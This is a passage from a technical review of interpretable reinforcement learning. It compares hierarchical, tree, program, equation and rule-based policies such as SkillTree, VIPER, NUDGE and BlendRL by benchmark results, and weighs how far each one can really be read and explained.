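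The kitchen robot's soft tree is hard to read because its weights apply to joint angles and cannot be displayed as pictures. The robot observes 60 numbers, so each node has 60 weights and a constant. A path through six nodes contains 366 numbers, and the whole tree of 63 nodes contains 3,843. In the third stage, Wen and colleagues therefore ran the soft tree, recorded which skill it chose in each state, and trained an ordinary tree to make the same choices with one test per node. They then let the ordinary tree control the robot, so a path through it is a faithful account of how a skill was selected.

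They tested the system on four simulated tasks: two sequences of kitchen chores, a tabletop task called CALVIN, and tidying an office. The kitchen and CALVIN tasks each have four subtasks. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed, with its spread, and the number of leaves.

| Agent | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL, a neural network with learned skills | 3.08 ± 0.46 | 2.82 ± 1.08 | 2.77 ± 1.46 | 1.48 ± 0.96 | – |
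| SPiRL with a codebook | 2.97 ± 0.41 | 2.04 ± 0.85 | 2.10 ± 0.81 | 1.69 ± 0.64 | – |
| Ordinary tree that imitates SPiRL | 2.11 ± 0.92 | 1.16 ± 0.78 | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 949–998 |
| SkillTree, soft tree | 2.90 ± 0.42 | 2.58 ± 0.80 | 1.90 ± 0.90 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, ordinary tree trained on the best runs | 3.25 ± 0.70 | 2.62 ± 0.76 | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 64 |

The final version of SkillTree beat the neural baseline on three tasks and trailed it on the second kitchen sequence, 2.62 to 2.82. Given the spreads, both kitchen results are close to ties. The soft tree did worse than SPiRL on three of the four tasks. Much of the later gain on CALVIN came from training only on the more successful runs, a step Wen and colleagues report only for their own tree. Still, the result contradicts the expectation that making the top level readable must greatly reduce performance.

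On the first kitchen sequence, the imitating tree has 987 leaves and SkillTree has 64, which are easier to read. But the comparison is less informative than it looks because it omits SkillTree's decoder, which produces nine numbers at each of up to 280 steps, or 2,520 numbers in a full episode. SkillTree can have few leaves because each one only has to select a skill.

### Reading the tree

Wen and colleagues also trained a tree only three levels deep, with at most eight leaves, that completed 3.03 subtasks on average in the first kitchen sequence. Its tests compare the positions of the arm and the objects with thresholds, so a path might read "joint 4 below this angle, kettle past this point, therefore skill 11". The kettle test is easy to understand, but understanding the joint test requires picturing the arm at that angle.

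The label "skill 11" is meaningless until someone finds out what the skill does. Wen and colleagues forced the robot to use a single skill for a whole episode, recorded which subtasks it completed, and repeated this for all 16 skills. Each skill tended to complete certain subtasks. These results give a reader a fair idea of what will happen when the tree picks skill 11, but they don't explain why the hand approaches the kettle from the left or show what it will do if a cup is in the way.

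On CALVIN, the final tree averaged 3.00 of the four subtasks with no spread, so it apparently finished exactly three every time. The fourth subtask is to switch on an LED. An engineer could check whether the tree picks a suitable skill at that point. If it does, the fault lies in the decoder, and the tree can't explain it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the low-level policy "still lacks explainability" because it relies on neural networks, and they suggest building explainable models into that level as future work.

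### Named skills, visible subgoals and learned rules

In SkillTree a person can read the conditions for choosing a skill but not the skill's meaning. *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes an agent trained in Minecraft whose skills a person can understand, though not the conditions for choosing them. Its tasks are two-word instructions that combine one of four verbs with one of six colours, such as "get blue" and "stack blue". The agent learns them in order of difficulty, and a policy for harder tasks can issue instructions to the policy it learned before. Its plan for "stack blue" is "get blue, find blue, put blue".

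At each step of such a plan, a *switch policy* decides whether to issue an instruction or take a primitive action, such as "turn left". An *instruction policy* picks the words of the instruction, and a third policy picks the primitive action. A table of learned probabilities, which Shu and colleagues call a stochastic temporal grammar, makes sensible orders more likely, such as finding a block before putting it down. The grammar doesn't affect the choice of primitive actions. Every instruction has a name, so a person can read which subtask comes next, and Shu and colleagues conclude that the agent can always give a human-interpretable description of its choices. But networks select the instructions, so the description doesn't explain why the agent chose a subtask.

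The subtask names in a displayed plan can mislead. In notes on a demonstration video, Salesforce, where the researchers did the work, explains that plans sometimes repeat a subtask because the higher policy learns to issue the same instruction again if the lower policy runs out of time. A viewer who sees "find blue, find blue" might think that the agent is looking for two blocks, when in fact the first search timed out. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) nevertheless describes the model as "inherently interpretable" and also lists its faster learning and good performance in new environments. The learning speed and performance are experimental results, while the interpretability follows from how Shu and colleagues designed the agent.

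In *Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019), a simulated robot arm's plan appears as green dots rather than words. Each dot marks a subgoal, a point in space chosen by the high-level policy. When the arm has to push a cube across a table, the dot appears roughly halfway to the target, and the arm pushes the cube there before continuing. The design did not restrict subgoals to the tabletop, but the agent learned to put them there because points inside the table or in mid-air led to low rewards. It learned about as fast as a standard method without the hierarchy, slightly slower on the pushing task and slightly faster on a task that required lifting.

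Beyret and colleagues also drew a heatmap of the value that the high-level policy gives to every possible subgoal on the table. After one round of training, the values were almost uniform. By the end, they had a clear peak between the cube and the target. The heatmap is a better explanation than the dot alone because it shows which alternatives the agent rated lower and by how much. But it depends on the task being nearly two-dimensional, and it explains only where the dot goes, not the gripper's movements, which a neural network still computes.

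Beyret and colleagues also use a simulated hand with 20 separate controls that turns a cube. Each subgoal is an orientation of the cube. In the example they show, the hand did not reach the subgoal in time, the display moved on to the final target, and the hand reached that anyway. They argue that the missed subgoal still helped, since the cube ended up closer to the target. That may be so, but an observer who expected the cube to reach the displayed orientation would have been wrong.

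The rules in SDRL come from a human expert. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, had the agent learn its rules from experience. Their robot crosses a map of 16 rooms, some of them behind coloured locks. It starts with the most general rule possible, that setting off from room X for room Y leads to room Y. When an attempt fails although a rule predicted success, the learning method adds conditions to that rule until it no longer makes the wrong prediction. When an attempt succeeds that no rule predicted, the method adds new rules. The robot ended up with two rules for reaching a room:

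- It reaches Y from X if a corridor connects them.
- It reaches Y from X if there is a lock of colour C between them and it has the key of colour C.

These are correct, and anyone can check them. Humans still chose the vocabulary, and the simulator supplied the truth values of statements such as "has the red key". On the training map, the method was about 40% more sample-efficient than an ordinary hierarchical agent and 30% more than SDRL. For this comparison, Xu and Fekri had removed SDRL's hand-written rules about state changes. They measured only sample efficiency and performance on new maps, and wrote that interpretability is "automatically given" because people can read logic rules.

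The part people can read, though, describes the building. The rules determine which rooms the robot can reach, learned values determine which room it heads for, and standard reinforcement learning supplies the movements. In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to visit coloured circles, and it learned that it could enter the yellow circle only after the red one. That rule explains why it did not go to yellow first, but not why it began with grey when red was also available, or why it took a wide route there.

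### When the explanation of an action is its subtask

One later system does offer an explanation for each primitive action. The agent in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) chooses a subtask and an action at every step. It reports the subtasks it has completed, its current subtask and a likely sequence for the rest. In one task it has to bring coffee and mail to an office. When it starts near the coffee, it plans to fetch the coffee, then the mail, and then go to the office. From another position it plans to fetch the mail first, which takes fewer steps. Han and colleagues interpret the current action as an attempt to complete the current subtask, such as fetching the coffee.

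The explanation that the agent is "trying to fetch the coffee" is true, and for some purposes it is enough. But it comes entirely from the choice of subtask, so it would be the same whichever direction the agent went, even if it took a wrong turn. It doesn't explain why the agent chose one direction over the others.

The systems differ in what they make readable and in what their designers measured.

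| System | What a person can read | What learned values or networks decide | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRL, by Lyu and colleagues | Rules, subtask names, the plan and its score | Movements, and which subtasks prove reliable | Game score, samples needed, success of each subtask |
| SkillTree, by Wen and colleagues | Tests that lead to a numbered skill | What each skill does, and the movements | Subtasks completed, leaves in the tree |
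| Shu and colleagues | Names of the skills in the plan | Order of the skills, and the movements | Learning speed, performance in new environments |
| Dot-to-Dot, by Beyret and colleagues | Position of each subgoal, value of the alternatives | Those values, and the movements | Success rate during training |
| Xu and Fekri | Conditions and effects of reaching a subgoal | Which subgoal to pursue, and the movements | Samples needed, performance on new maps |
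| Han and colleagues | Past, current and likely future subtasks | Order of the subtasks, and the movements | Learning speed on eight tasks |

None of the measurements in the last column involves a person reading a plan. The movements are unreadable in all six systems, and only SDRL and SkillTree have a readable procedure for picking the next subtask. In the other four, a network or a set of learned values picks it.

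### Does a readable subtask guarantee an interpretable one?

In *TDM*, the follow-up to SDRL, Lyu and colleagues made a stronger claim, arguing that a feasible subtask is guaranteed to be interpretable if its symbolic transition is. A symbolic transition is one step of the plan, from one described state to the next. Subtasks that turn out to be infeasible are "uninterpretable" because they contribute to no readable plan.

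The claim has a formal setting. TDM looks for the plan Π with the highest average success ratio, as long as the plan is interpretable enough:

maximise (1/|Π|) Σ ε(o), subject to I(Π) > δ

Here |Π| is the number of subtasks in the plan, ε(o) is the success ratio of subtask o, I is a function that scores how interpretable a plan is, and δ is the lowest acceptable score. Requiring a score of at least δ would be a real constraint if someone could write down I. Lyu and colleagues explain that interpretability is qualitative and hard to express as a formula, so they rely on the symbolic rules to satisfy the condition. They therefore assume that the plans are interpretable enough, and their experiments offer a way to test this.

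They ran TDM on the same 13 subtasks in Montezuma's Revenge, with the same outcome. The trip from the lower right ladder straight to the key was never learnable, so it is uninterpretable by their definition. Yet it is described as clearly as the trip from the lower left ladder to the key, which succeeded. Subtask 8 is a bigger problem for the definition. It was feasible at 90% and infeasible at 0%, so it would have gone from interpretable to uninterpretable during training, although its description had not changed. The definition tracks whether the network can do the subtask, which is worth knowing but is different from whether the subtask is interpretable.

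In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues put bumpers on a grid but left them out of the symbolic rules. The penalty was 30 for hitting a red bumper and 15 for a yellow one. A planner that could not learn chose the shortest plans, which were poor ones here, while TDM learned to go around the bumpers. This is a strength of the design, as Lyu and colleagues point out, because the expert does not have to describe everything. But someone who reads the rules will find no reason for the detour, because the agent avoids the bumpers through learned values and its symbolic vocabulary has no term for them.

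If the perception module is accurate, a person who reads a symbolic transition knows what must be true when the subtask starts and when it ends. They know this whether the network carrying out the subtask is skilled or clumsy, so it isn't an interpretation of what the network does.

Lyu and colleagues also compared TDM with hDQN in a table of ratings. They rated both agents as interpretable, but rated TDM "strong" and hDQN "weak" on robustness and on how descriptive and persuasive their explanations are. The robustness rating has some numerical support, since TDM's results varied less between runs. The persuasiveness rating is based on TDM's trust scores. Lyu and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and did not ask anyone else to read the two agents' plans, although only readers can show whether an explanation persuades them.

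## Benchmark comparisons: policies that can be read down to the action

In most of the agents described so far, a person can read which subtask comes next, but a neural network chooses the movements. Other agents use no neural network once trained. A decision tree, program, equation or set of rules picks each primitive action, so the calculation that produced an action also explains it. Researchers usually test these policies on standard tasks and compare their scores with those of neural networks. The comparisons measure how much performance is lost by using a readable policy, but not whether anyone understands it.

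### Copying a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an earlier method for doing so failed even on cart-pole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their method, VIPER, trains a neural network first and then teaches a tree to imitate it:

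1. Let the current tree play (in the first round, the network plays) and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add the results to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from this collection, picking the important states more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the best tree.

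Because the tree does the playing, it gets training on the states that its own mistakes lead to. The importance of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the network's own choice and the second term is the value of the worst available action. In the video game Pong, the three moves (up, down and stay) are worth nearly the same while the ball is travelling toward the opponent, so w is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses the point and w is large. A small tree can therefore use its few tests where mistakes are expensive.

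On Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes scored a perfect 21, as the network did. Imitation without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, so the last point took another 642 nodes. The cart-pole tree has three nodes, a single test and two leaves. It pushes one way if one measurement is below a threshold and the other way if not, and it earned the maximum reward. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach 96% of the network's score.

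Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them mathematically. They trained a 31-node tree to copy a neural network that played a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a theorem prover found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They examined that part of the tree, found a bad action and added one test at the top to prevent it. The prover then confirmed that the repaired tree never loses. The network did not lose from the same starting position, so copying had introduced the flaw, but nobody could rule out other flaws in the network.

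### Searching for a program

A program can remember past readings and do arithmetic, which a plain tree cannot. Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They first trained a neural driver. A person then wrote a *sketch*, a template that fixes the general form of the program and leaves the details open. It allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and correct an error based on its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing.

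The search starts from a program that roughly imitates the neural driver. It tries programs with a similar structure, shortest first, tunes their constants and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. The new program then drives a lap, the network labels the situations that came up, and the search repeats until the reward stops improving. One resulting program controls the accelerator:

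- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, set the target engine speed r to 0.44. Otherwise set it to 0.40.
- Acceleration = 3.97(r − R₀) + 0.01 Σ(r − R) + 48.79(R₋₁ − R₀)

R₀ is the latest engine speed, R₋₁ is the one before, and the sum covers the last five readings. If the car is on the centre line and the engine has held steady at 0.40, the three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and 0, so the program accelerates gently. If the previous reading had been 0.39, the last term would be −0.488 and the total about −0.33. The program would ease off because the engine speed was rising quickly, even though it was still below the target. This calculation fully explains the action, but not why the constant is 48.79, which is the value that best matched the network.

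The programs were slower than the neural driver, by 13% per lap on an easy track and 45% on a harder one. But on four tracks that neither had driven before, the programs always finished, while the network always crashed. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. On the easy track, a program without the readable "if" was only 0.04 seconds slower.

### Equations for continuous control

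Robots often need a number, such as a force, rather than a choice from a list. A symbolic policy for such a task can be a short equation. For balancing a pole, it might be

force = 10 × angle + 2 × angular speed

To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the pole leans 0.05 to the right and is falling at 0.1, the force is 0.7 to the right, with 0.5 from the lean and 0.2 from the fall.

*Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) trains a neural network to write such equations one symbol at a time. Each equation controls the task in a simulator, and the reward it earns is used to train the network to write better ones. After training, only the equation is needed to choose actions. Over eight benchmark tasks, the equations had a better average rank and average reward than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

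*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes equations that play video games using the positions of objects on the screen. It reports that the equations for harder games were more complex and used more objects. The readable form did help on a new game, however. An equation trained on Adventure Island 3 scored 1,950 on Adventure Island 2 without further training, while two neural agents also trained on Adventure Island 3 never scored more than 200.

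For tasks that require memory, *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024) adds hidden variables, each with an equation for its rate of change, and computes the action from them. A person can still read every equation, but has to work out what each hidden variable stands for to understand the action.

### Weighted rules over objects

NUDGE, a system that Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) present in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, learns rules about objects. It starts with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds conditions one at a time. It keeps the rules whose actions best match those of a trained neural network, then learns a weight for each rule by reinforcement learning. In GetOut, a small game in which the agent has to fetch a key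 and reach a door, the result was five rules:

| Weight | Action | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | Jump | An enemy is close |
| 0.315 | Go left | The agent has no key, and the key is to its left |
| 0.296 | Go left | The agent has the key, and the door is to its left |
| 0.291 | Go right | The agent has no key, and the key is to its right |
| 0.562 | Go right | The agent has the key, and the door is to its right |

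A similar rule set from the Atari game Kangaroo shows how rules of this kind produce an action. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, work through a state in which the kangaroo needs to reach a ladder:

1. An object detector supplies the positions of the player and the ladder.
2. Small functions convert the positions into degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "On the same floor as the ladder" gets 0.9, "on the ladder" gets 0.3 and "the ladder is to the right" gets 0.8.
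3. Each rule multiplies its conditions. "Go up if on the ladder and on the same floor" gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. "Go right if the ladder is to the right and on the same floor" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
4. Each result is multiplied by the rule's weight, which is 1 in this example.
5. A standard formula turns the results into probabilities. If these are the only two actions, the probability of going right is e^0.72 / (e^0.72 + e^0.27) ≈ 61%.

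The agent then draws an action at random with these probabilities. If it goes right, the explanation is that the ladder was probably to its right and on the same floor. If it goes up, which happens 39% of the time, the explanation has to include the random draw.

Delfosse and colleagues found that NUDGE, using rules supervised by an expert, beat a neural agent on the Atari game Asterix and roughly matched it on Freeway. In another game, the agent has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. When the researchers made colour matter instead of size, they replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in the rules, and NUDGE scored 3.26 without retraining. The neural agent, which they could not edit this way, scored −0.37.

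### What each method gets in advance

The scores depend partly on the help each method receives before it starts learning.

| Method | Size of the policy | What people or other programs supply | Result against a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues | 3 to 9,757 nodes | A trained network, and a few named measurements in place of the screen | Equal on cart-pole and Pong, 96% on half-cheetah |
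| Program search, by Verma and colleagues | A few lines | A trained network, readings from 29 sensors, and the sketch | Laps 13% and 45% slower |
| Equation search, by Landajuela and colleagues | Short equations | Measurements of the system, and operations to combine them | Better on average over eight tasks |
| NUDGE, by Delfosse and colleagues | 5 to 8 rules in three small games | A trained network, a list of objects, and predicates such as "close by" | Better on Asterix, similar on Freeway |

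None of these policies starts from raw pixels. In Pong, the tree receives numbers such as the ball's position and speed, which a separate program has already extracted. SDRL likewise depends on a separate perception module, and its plan is only as reliable as that module. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its vocabulary of objects and predicates is rich enough.

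### Where the network comes back

Shindo and colleagues argue that rules alone are not enough for fast games. Actions that involve "low-level reactions with subtle movements", they write, are hard or impossible to encode as symbols. BlendRL therefore runs a rule-based policy and a neural policy side by side and mixes their probabilities:

π(s) = β · π_neural(s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(s)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. Rules can also set it. In Kangaroo, the learned rules favour the network when a monkey (weight 0.78) or a falling coconut (0.51) is close, and the logic policy when nothing is around (0.11). The system trains both policies together, with an extra term that discourages relying on only one.

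GPT-4o, a large language model, writes the rules and the functions that evaluate their conditions. The prompt contains a plain-English version of each rule, such as "Go up if the player is on the ladder", so the model mostly translates, although Shindo and colleagues present the method as a way to do without an expert. Without examples of the required format, GPT-4o never produced a valid rule set in ten attempts per game.

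The table shows the scores. The "best other symbolic agent" is a different system in each game.

| Game | Human | Neural (DQN) | Neural (PPO) | NUDGE | Best other symbolic agent | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,739 | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 4,050 | 12,619 |
| Seaquest | 4,425 | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 2,666 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | 7,320 | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 1,838 | 3,541 |

NUDGE and BlendRL used the same rules for choosing actions in this comparison, so the gap between their scores comes from BlendRL's neural policy and its blending. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, NUDGE scored 64 points and BlendRL scored 4,204.

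This is weaker evidence than it looks that quick reactions need a network, because the rules were deliberately incomplete. To test whether the network could fill gaps in the rules, Shindo and colleagues left out of the prompts that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies and jump over barrels. A submarine whose rules never mention shooting will score badly in a shooting game. The experiment shows that a network can supply a missing skill, but it doesn't show that the skill can't be written as rules.

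There is evidence that low-level control can often be written in symbolic form. Under the NUDGE rules for GetOut, the agent jumps when an enemy is close, and VIPER's tree plays Pong, a game of pure reaction, without losing a point. The half-cheetah tree controls a running robot almost as well as a network does, but it has nearly 5,000 tests, too many for anyone to take in. It may be more accurate to say that subtle movements are hard to encode in a form short enough to read.

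BlendRL's reactive decisions are still opaque. The blending rules are readable, so a person can find out that the network took over because a monkey was close, but not why the agent then punched instead of stepping back. People are most likely to ask about these decisions, because the agent loses a life if it makes a mistake. As the Seaquest agent improved during training and met more enemies, it left more of its decisions to the network.

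The explanations can mislead here too. Shindo and colleagues report that when the neural policy dominates, the logic policy still produces clear explanations, but they may leave out the enemy that matters. If β is 0.9, the rules add at most 0.1 to the probability of any action, yet their explanations are still clearer than the neural policy's, which are heatmaps of important pixels that the researchers describe as noisy.

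BlendRL can also use a language model to explain its actions in full sentences. The model receives a description of the game, the facts given to the rules and the action taken. The printed prompts do not include β, so the same facts and action would produce the same kind of explanation whether the rules or the network chose the action. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the related concern that a language model may explain a policy from prior knowledge of the game.

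### A network above and rules below

In *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that hierarchical agents cannot explain specific decisions because "their low-level policy is still a black box policy". In their own policy, a neural network makes the high-level choice of action type, such as "take", "cut" or "cook", and rules choose the particular action.

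They tested this on text-based cooking games. The agent receives a graph of facts, such as "potato, needs, sliced", and picks a sentence such as "slice potato with knife". To learn the rules, the system collects examples from a trained neural agent and looks for facts that are common when a given type of action occurs but uncommon overall. The importance of a fact e for action type k is

I(e) = freq_k(e) × log(1 / freq(e))

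where freq_k(e) is how often the fact appears in examples of that type and freq(e) is how often it appears in all examples. For cutting, the system found four important facts: the player holds the object, the recipe needs it cut in a certain way, the object is part of the recipe, and it is still uncut. Each possible action then earns one point for each of its facts that is true.

Suppose the player holds an uncut potato and the recipe calls for sliced potato. "Slice potato with knife" scores 4, while "dice potato with knife" scores 3 because the recipe does not call for diced potato. An action-level explanation needs this kind of comparison, which explains why the agent sliced the potato instead of dicing it.

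On unseen games at the second of four difficulty levels, the hybrid policy scored 100 and the neural agent that had taught it scored 68. When Mu and colleagues replaced the rules with a second network at the easiest level, the score on unseen games fell from 100 to 70, so the rules helped the agent generalise. At the hardest level, however, the rules hurt performance on the training games, where the hybrid policy scored 65.5 and the neural agent scored 100.

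The rules explain why the agent sliced the potato, but not why the higher level chose cutting over cooking. SkillTree has the opposite gap, with a readable choice of skill but opaque movements. The rule-based approach also suits cooking games better than robots, because the game carries out "slice potato with knife" as a single primitive action. For a robot, slicing would be a whole subtask, and the movements of the knife would still need a policy.

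### Explaining what a safety shield forbids

Sometimes a person mainly wants to know why an agent did not do something. The reason may be a *shield*, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Software computes the shield in advance from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen, and the agent itself can be a neural network. A shield comes with a safety guarantee, but it can be as hard to read as a network. Engineers often write controllers as decision trees, but a shield usually allows several actions in each state, which makes its tree too large to be a useful explanation.

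*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder et al., 2025) replaces the single large tree with a hierarchy of small ones. A top-level tree classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. At runtime, the system also builds a small local tree that explains which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why the others are unsafe. In the paper's experiments, these trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. The method needs no information beyond what the shield already uses.

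A shield with a readable decision tree can explain individual actions even when the policy is unreadable, but only the forbidden ones. If a shield keeps the taxi off the centre of the five-by-five grid, its tree can explain why the taxi did not drive onto that square. The taxi still has 34 shortest routes to choose from, so about 5.1 of the original 6.1 bits of information about the route are still missing. The explanation is enough for someone who only cares about why the taxi avoids the centre.

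### When a readable policy stops being readable

Size is the most obvious limit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reader can trace how a VIPER tree reached a particular action but cannot work through a deep tree as a whole. Bastani and colleagues used trees of at most 16 levels in their main Pong comparison, so explaining a single move takes a manageable 16 tests or fewer. Predicting how the agent will play, or spotting a mistake like the oscillating paddle, requires understanding all 769 nodes.

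Some of that size is unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance optimally. More recent methods skip the imitation step. *Information Templates* (2025) compares its tree policy with one trained as a smooth tree and then converted into ordinary yes-or-no tests, which can lose performance, and with an ordinary tree trained directly, which avoids that loss. *SPOT* (2025) also optimises trees directly. Its example of a readable policy is a tree two levels deep, but the task is a four-by-four grid. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) returns to the problem of tree size.

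Programs also become harder to read as they grow. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs for scheduling tasks and proves that deeper programs can express stronger policies, but it caps the depth at four because "large programs are hard for humans to understand". Even with this cap, it uses a language model to explain a sample program. A policy that needs a separate explanation loses part of the benefit of being readable by design, and the explanation may not be faithful to the policy.

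A short policy can also be unreadable if its inputs have no meaning to the reader. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) approximates neural policies for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with linear formulas. One of them begins

f(x) = 7.37 + 0.000277 x₂ − 0.000194 x₄ − 0.0083 x₅ …

and has eight inputs in all. Anyone can do the sum. But until someone explains what x₅ stands for, the formula conveys no more about Ms. Pac-Man than "skill 11" conveys about a kitchen.

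Names can create the opposite problem by making a rule seem clearer than it is. In NUDGE's fish game, a rule called "left to eat" has the agent go left if a fish is close and to its left. The rule has no condition on the fish's size, so it applies equally to a big fish that would eat the agent. Delfosse and colleagues explain that they added these names themselves for clarity, so the agent uses the rule's conditions but not the motive its name suggests.

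The conditions also depend on code that most readers will never check. In the code that Shindo and colleagues print for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the function for "close by" returns a higher number the farther away the object is, the opposite of what its name means. The printed version may be a simplification, since the agent does hand control to its network near enemies. But a person who reads only "if a monkey is close by, use the network" has no reason to suspect that the function might not match its name.

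A list of rules without its weights can be a poor guide to behavior. Delfosse and colleagues ran NUDGE with the same rules but with every weight set to 1. In a game about opening chests, the average score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play.

### Did the 2021 challenge get an answer?

Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed interpretable reinforcement learning as the last of ten grand challenges. They thought that no general, well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning existed. They also rejected the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, which *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) summarizes as "a false dichotomy".

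Small trees and short equations match or beat neural networks on cart-pole, on a symbolic version of Pong and on average over Landajuela's eight tasks. Readable policies fall further behind on harder tasks such as racing, where their laps were 45% slower. On the three Atari games in Shindo's comparison, the agent with the best scores contains a neural network.

The 2021 verdict still seems right about generality. Each method works only after someone has supplied a sketch, a detector, a set of predicates or a few meaningful measurements, and most of this has to be redone for each new task. The methods from 2025 and 2026 mainly make policies smaller or easier to train, but they still need a vocabulary.

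Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that follows "a domain-specific set of constraints" that make its reasoning understandable. By that definition, a policy for racing cars needs constraints that make sense to people who know about racing, and those constraints will not suit a cooking game. A general recipe for building interpretable policies is possible, and VIPER comes close to being one, but a general method that needs no knowledge of the domain might be a contradiction in terms.

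### What a score leaves out

The scores also didn't fully capture how the policies behaved. The tree with a perfect score on toy Pong could still lose from a position that 50 test games might never reveal. Bastani and colleagues also trained a cart-pole tree that earned the full 200 points, then found that neither the tree nor the network it had copied was stable, meaning that neither reliably brought the pole back to upright. The reward required only that the pole not fall too far, so a full score did not show that a policy could balance it.

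Scores are even less informative about how easy a policy is to understand. A tree with 769 nodes and a tree with 7,967 both score 21 at Pong. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and printed their programs for readers to judge. Counting nodes, inputs or conditions is a reasonable substitute, but by that measure the Ms. Pac-Man formula, with eight inputs, is slightly simpler than NUDGE's five rules for GetOut, which have nine conditions. Most people would find the rules much easier to follow.

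## Analyses of single decisions: explaining one action after the fact

When a neural network chooses the movements, a person can still ask about a single movement afterwards. Suppose an obstacle lies between a wheeled robot and its goal to the west, and the robot takes a step south. Its plan contains only "go to the goal", which fits a step in almost any direction. The table lists six ways to explain the step, with an invented answer for each.

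| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the step south |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Which kinds of reward make this action better than that one? | West would cost 7 more in obstacle penalties and save 4 on distance |
| Success probabilities | How often did each action lead to success in the past? | South reached the goal 60% of the time, west 25% |
| Facts in words | Which known facts had the most weight? | "The obstacle is to the west" |
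| Saliency map | Which parts of the image affected the choice? | A bright patch over the obstacle |
| Shapley values | How much did each input contribute? | The obstacle's position added 35 percentage points to the probability of going south |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different? | With the obstacle a metre further north, the robot would have gone west |

All six answers could be true of the same step. Some are much easier to check than others.

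### Splitting the reward into parts

The action values in the taxi example can be split by type of reward. Driving toward the destination has a value of 48, which is −2 for driving plus 50 for the delivery. Trying to drop the passenger off too early has a value of 38 because it adds a penalty of −10 to the same two rewards.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train agents that keep such items separate. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts. For each part c, the agent learns its own action value Q_c(s, a), which counts future reward of that type only. It then takes the action with the highest sum:

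Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract one set of values from the other, part by part. They call the result the *reward difference explanation*:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Take the robot with its goal behind the obstacle. At every step it loses some reward for its distance from the goal (navigation) and some for being near the obstacle. With invented values:

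| Goal behind the obstacle | Navigation | Obstacle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −40 | −9 | −49 |
| South | −44 | −2 | −46 |
| South minus West | −4 | +7 | +3 |

South wins by 3, because 7 points of avoided obstacle penalty outweigh 4 points of extra distance. Now move the goal to the east and leave the robot and the obstacle where they are:

| Goal on the other side | Navigation | Obstacle | Total |
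|---|---|---|---|
| East | −40 | −1 | −41 |
| South | −44 | −0.5 | −44.5 |
| East minus South | +4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |

The robot goes east because of the distance. The obstacle part of South's value has also changed, from −2 to −0.5, although a step south ends on the same spot as before. It changed because an action value covers the whole drive that follows the step, and that drive now leads away from the obstacle.

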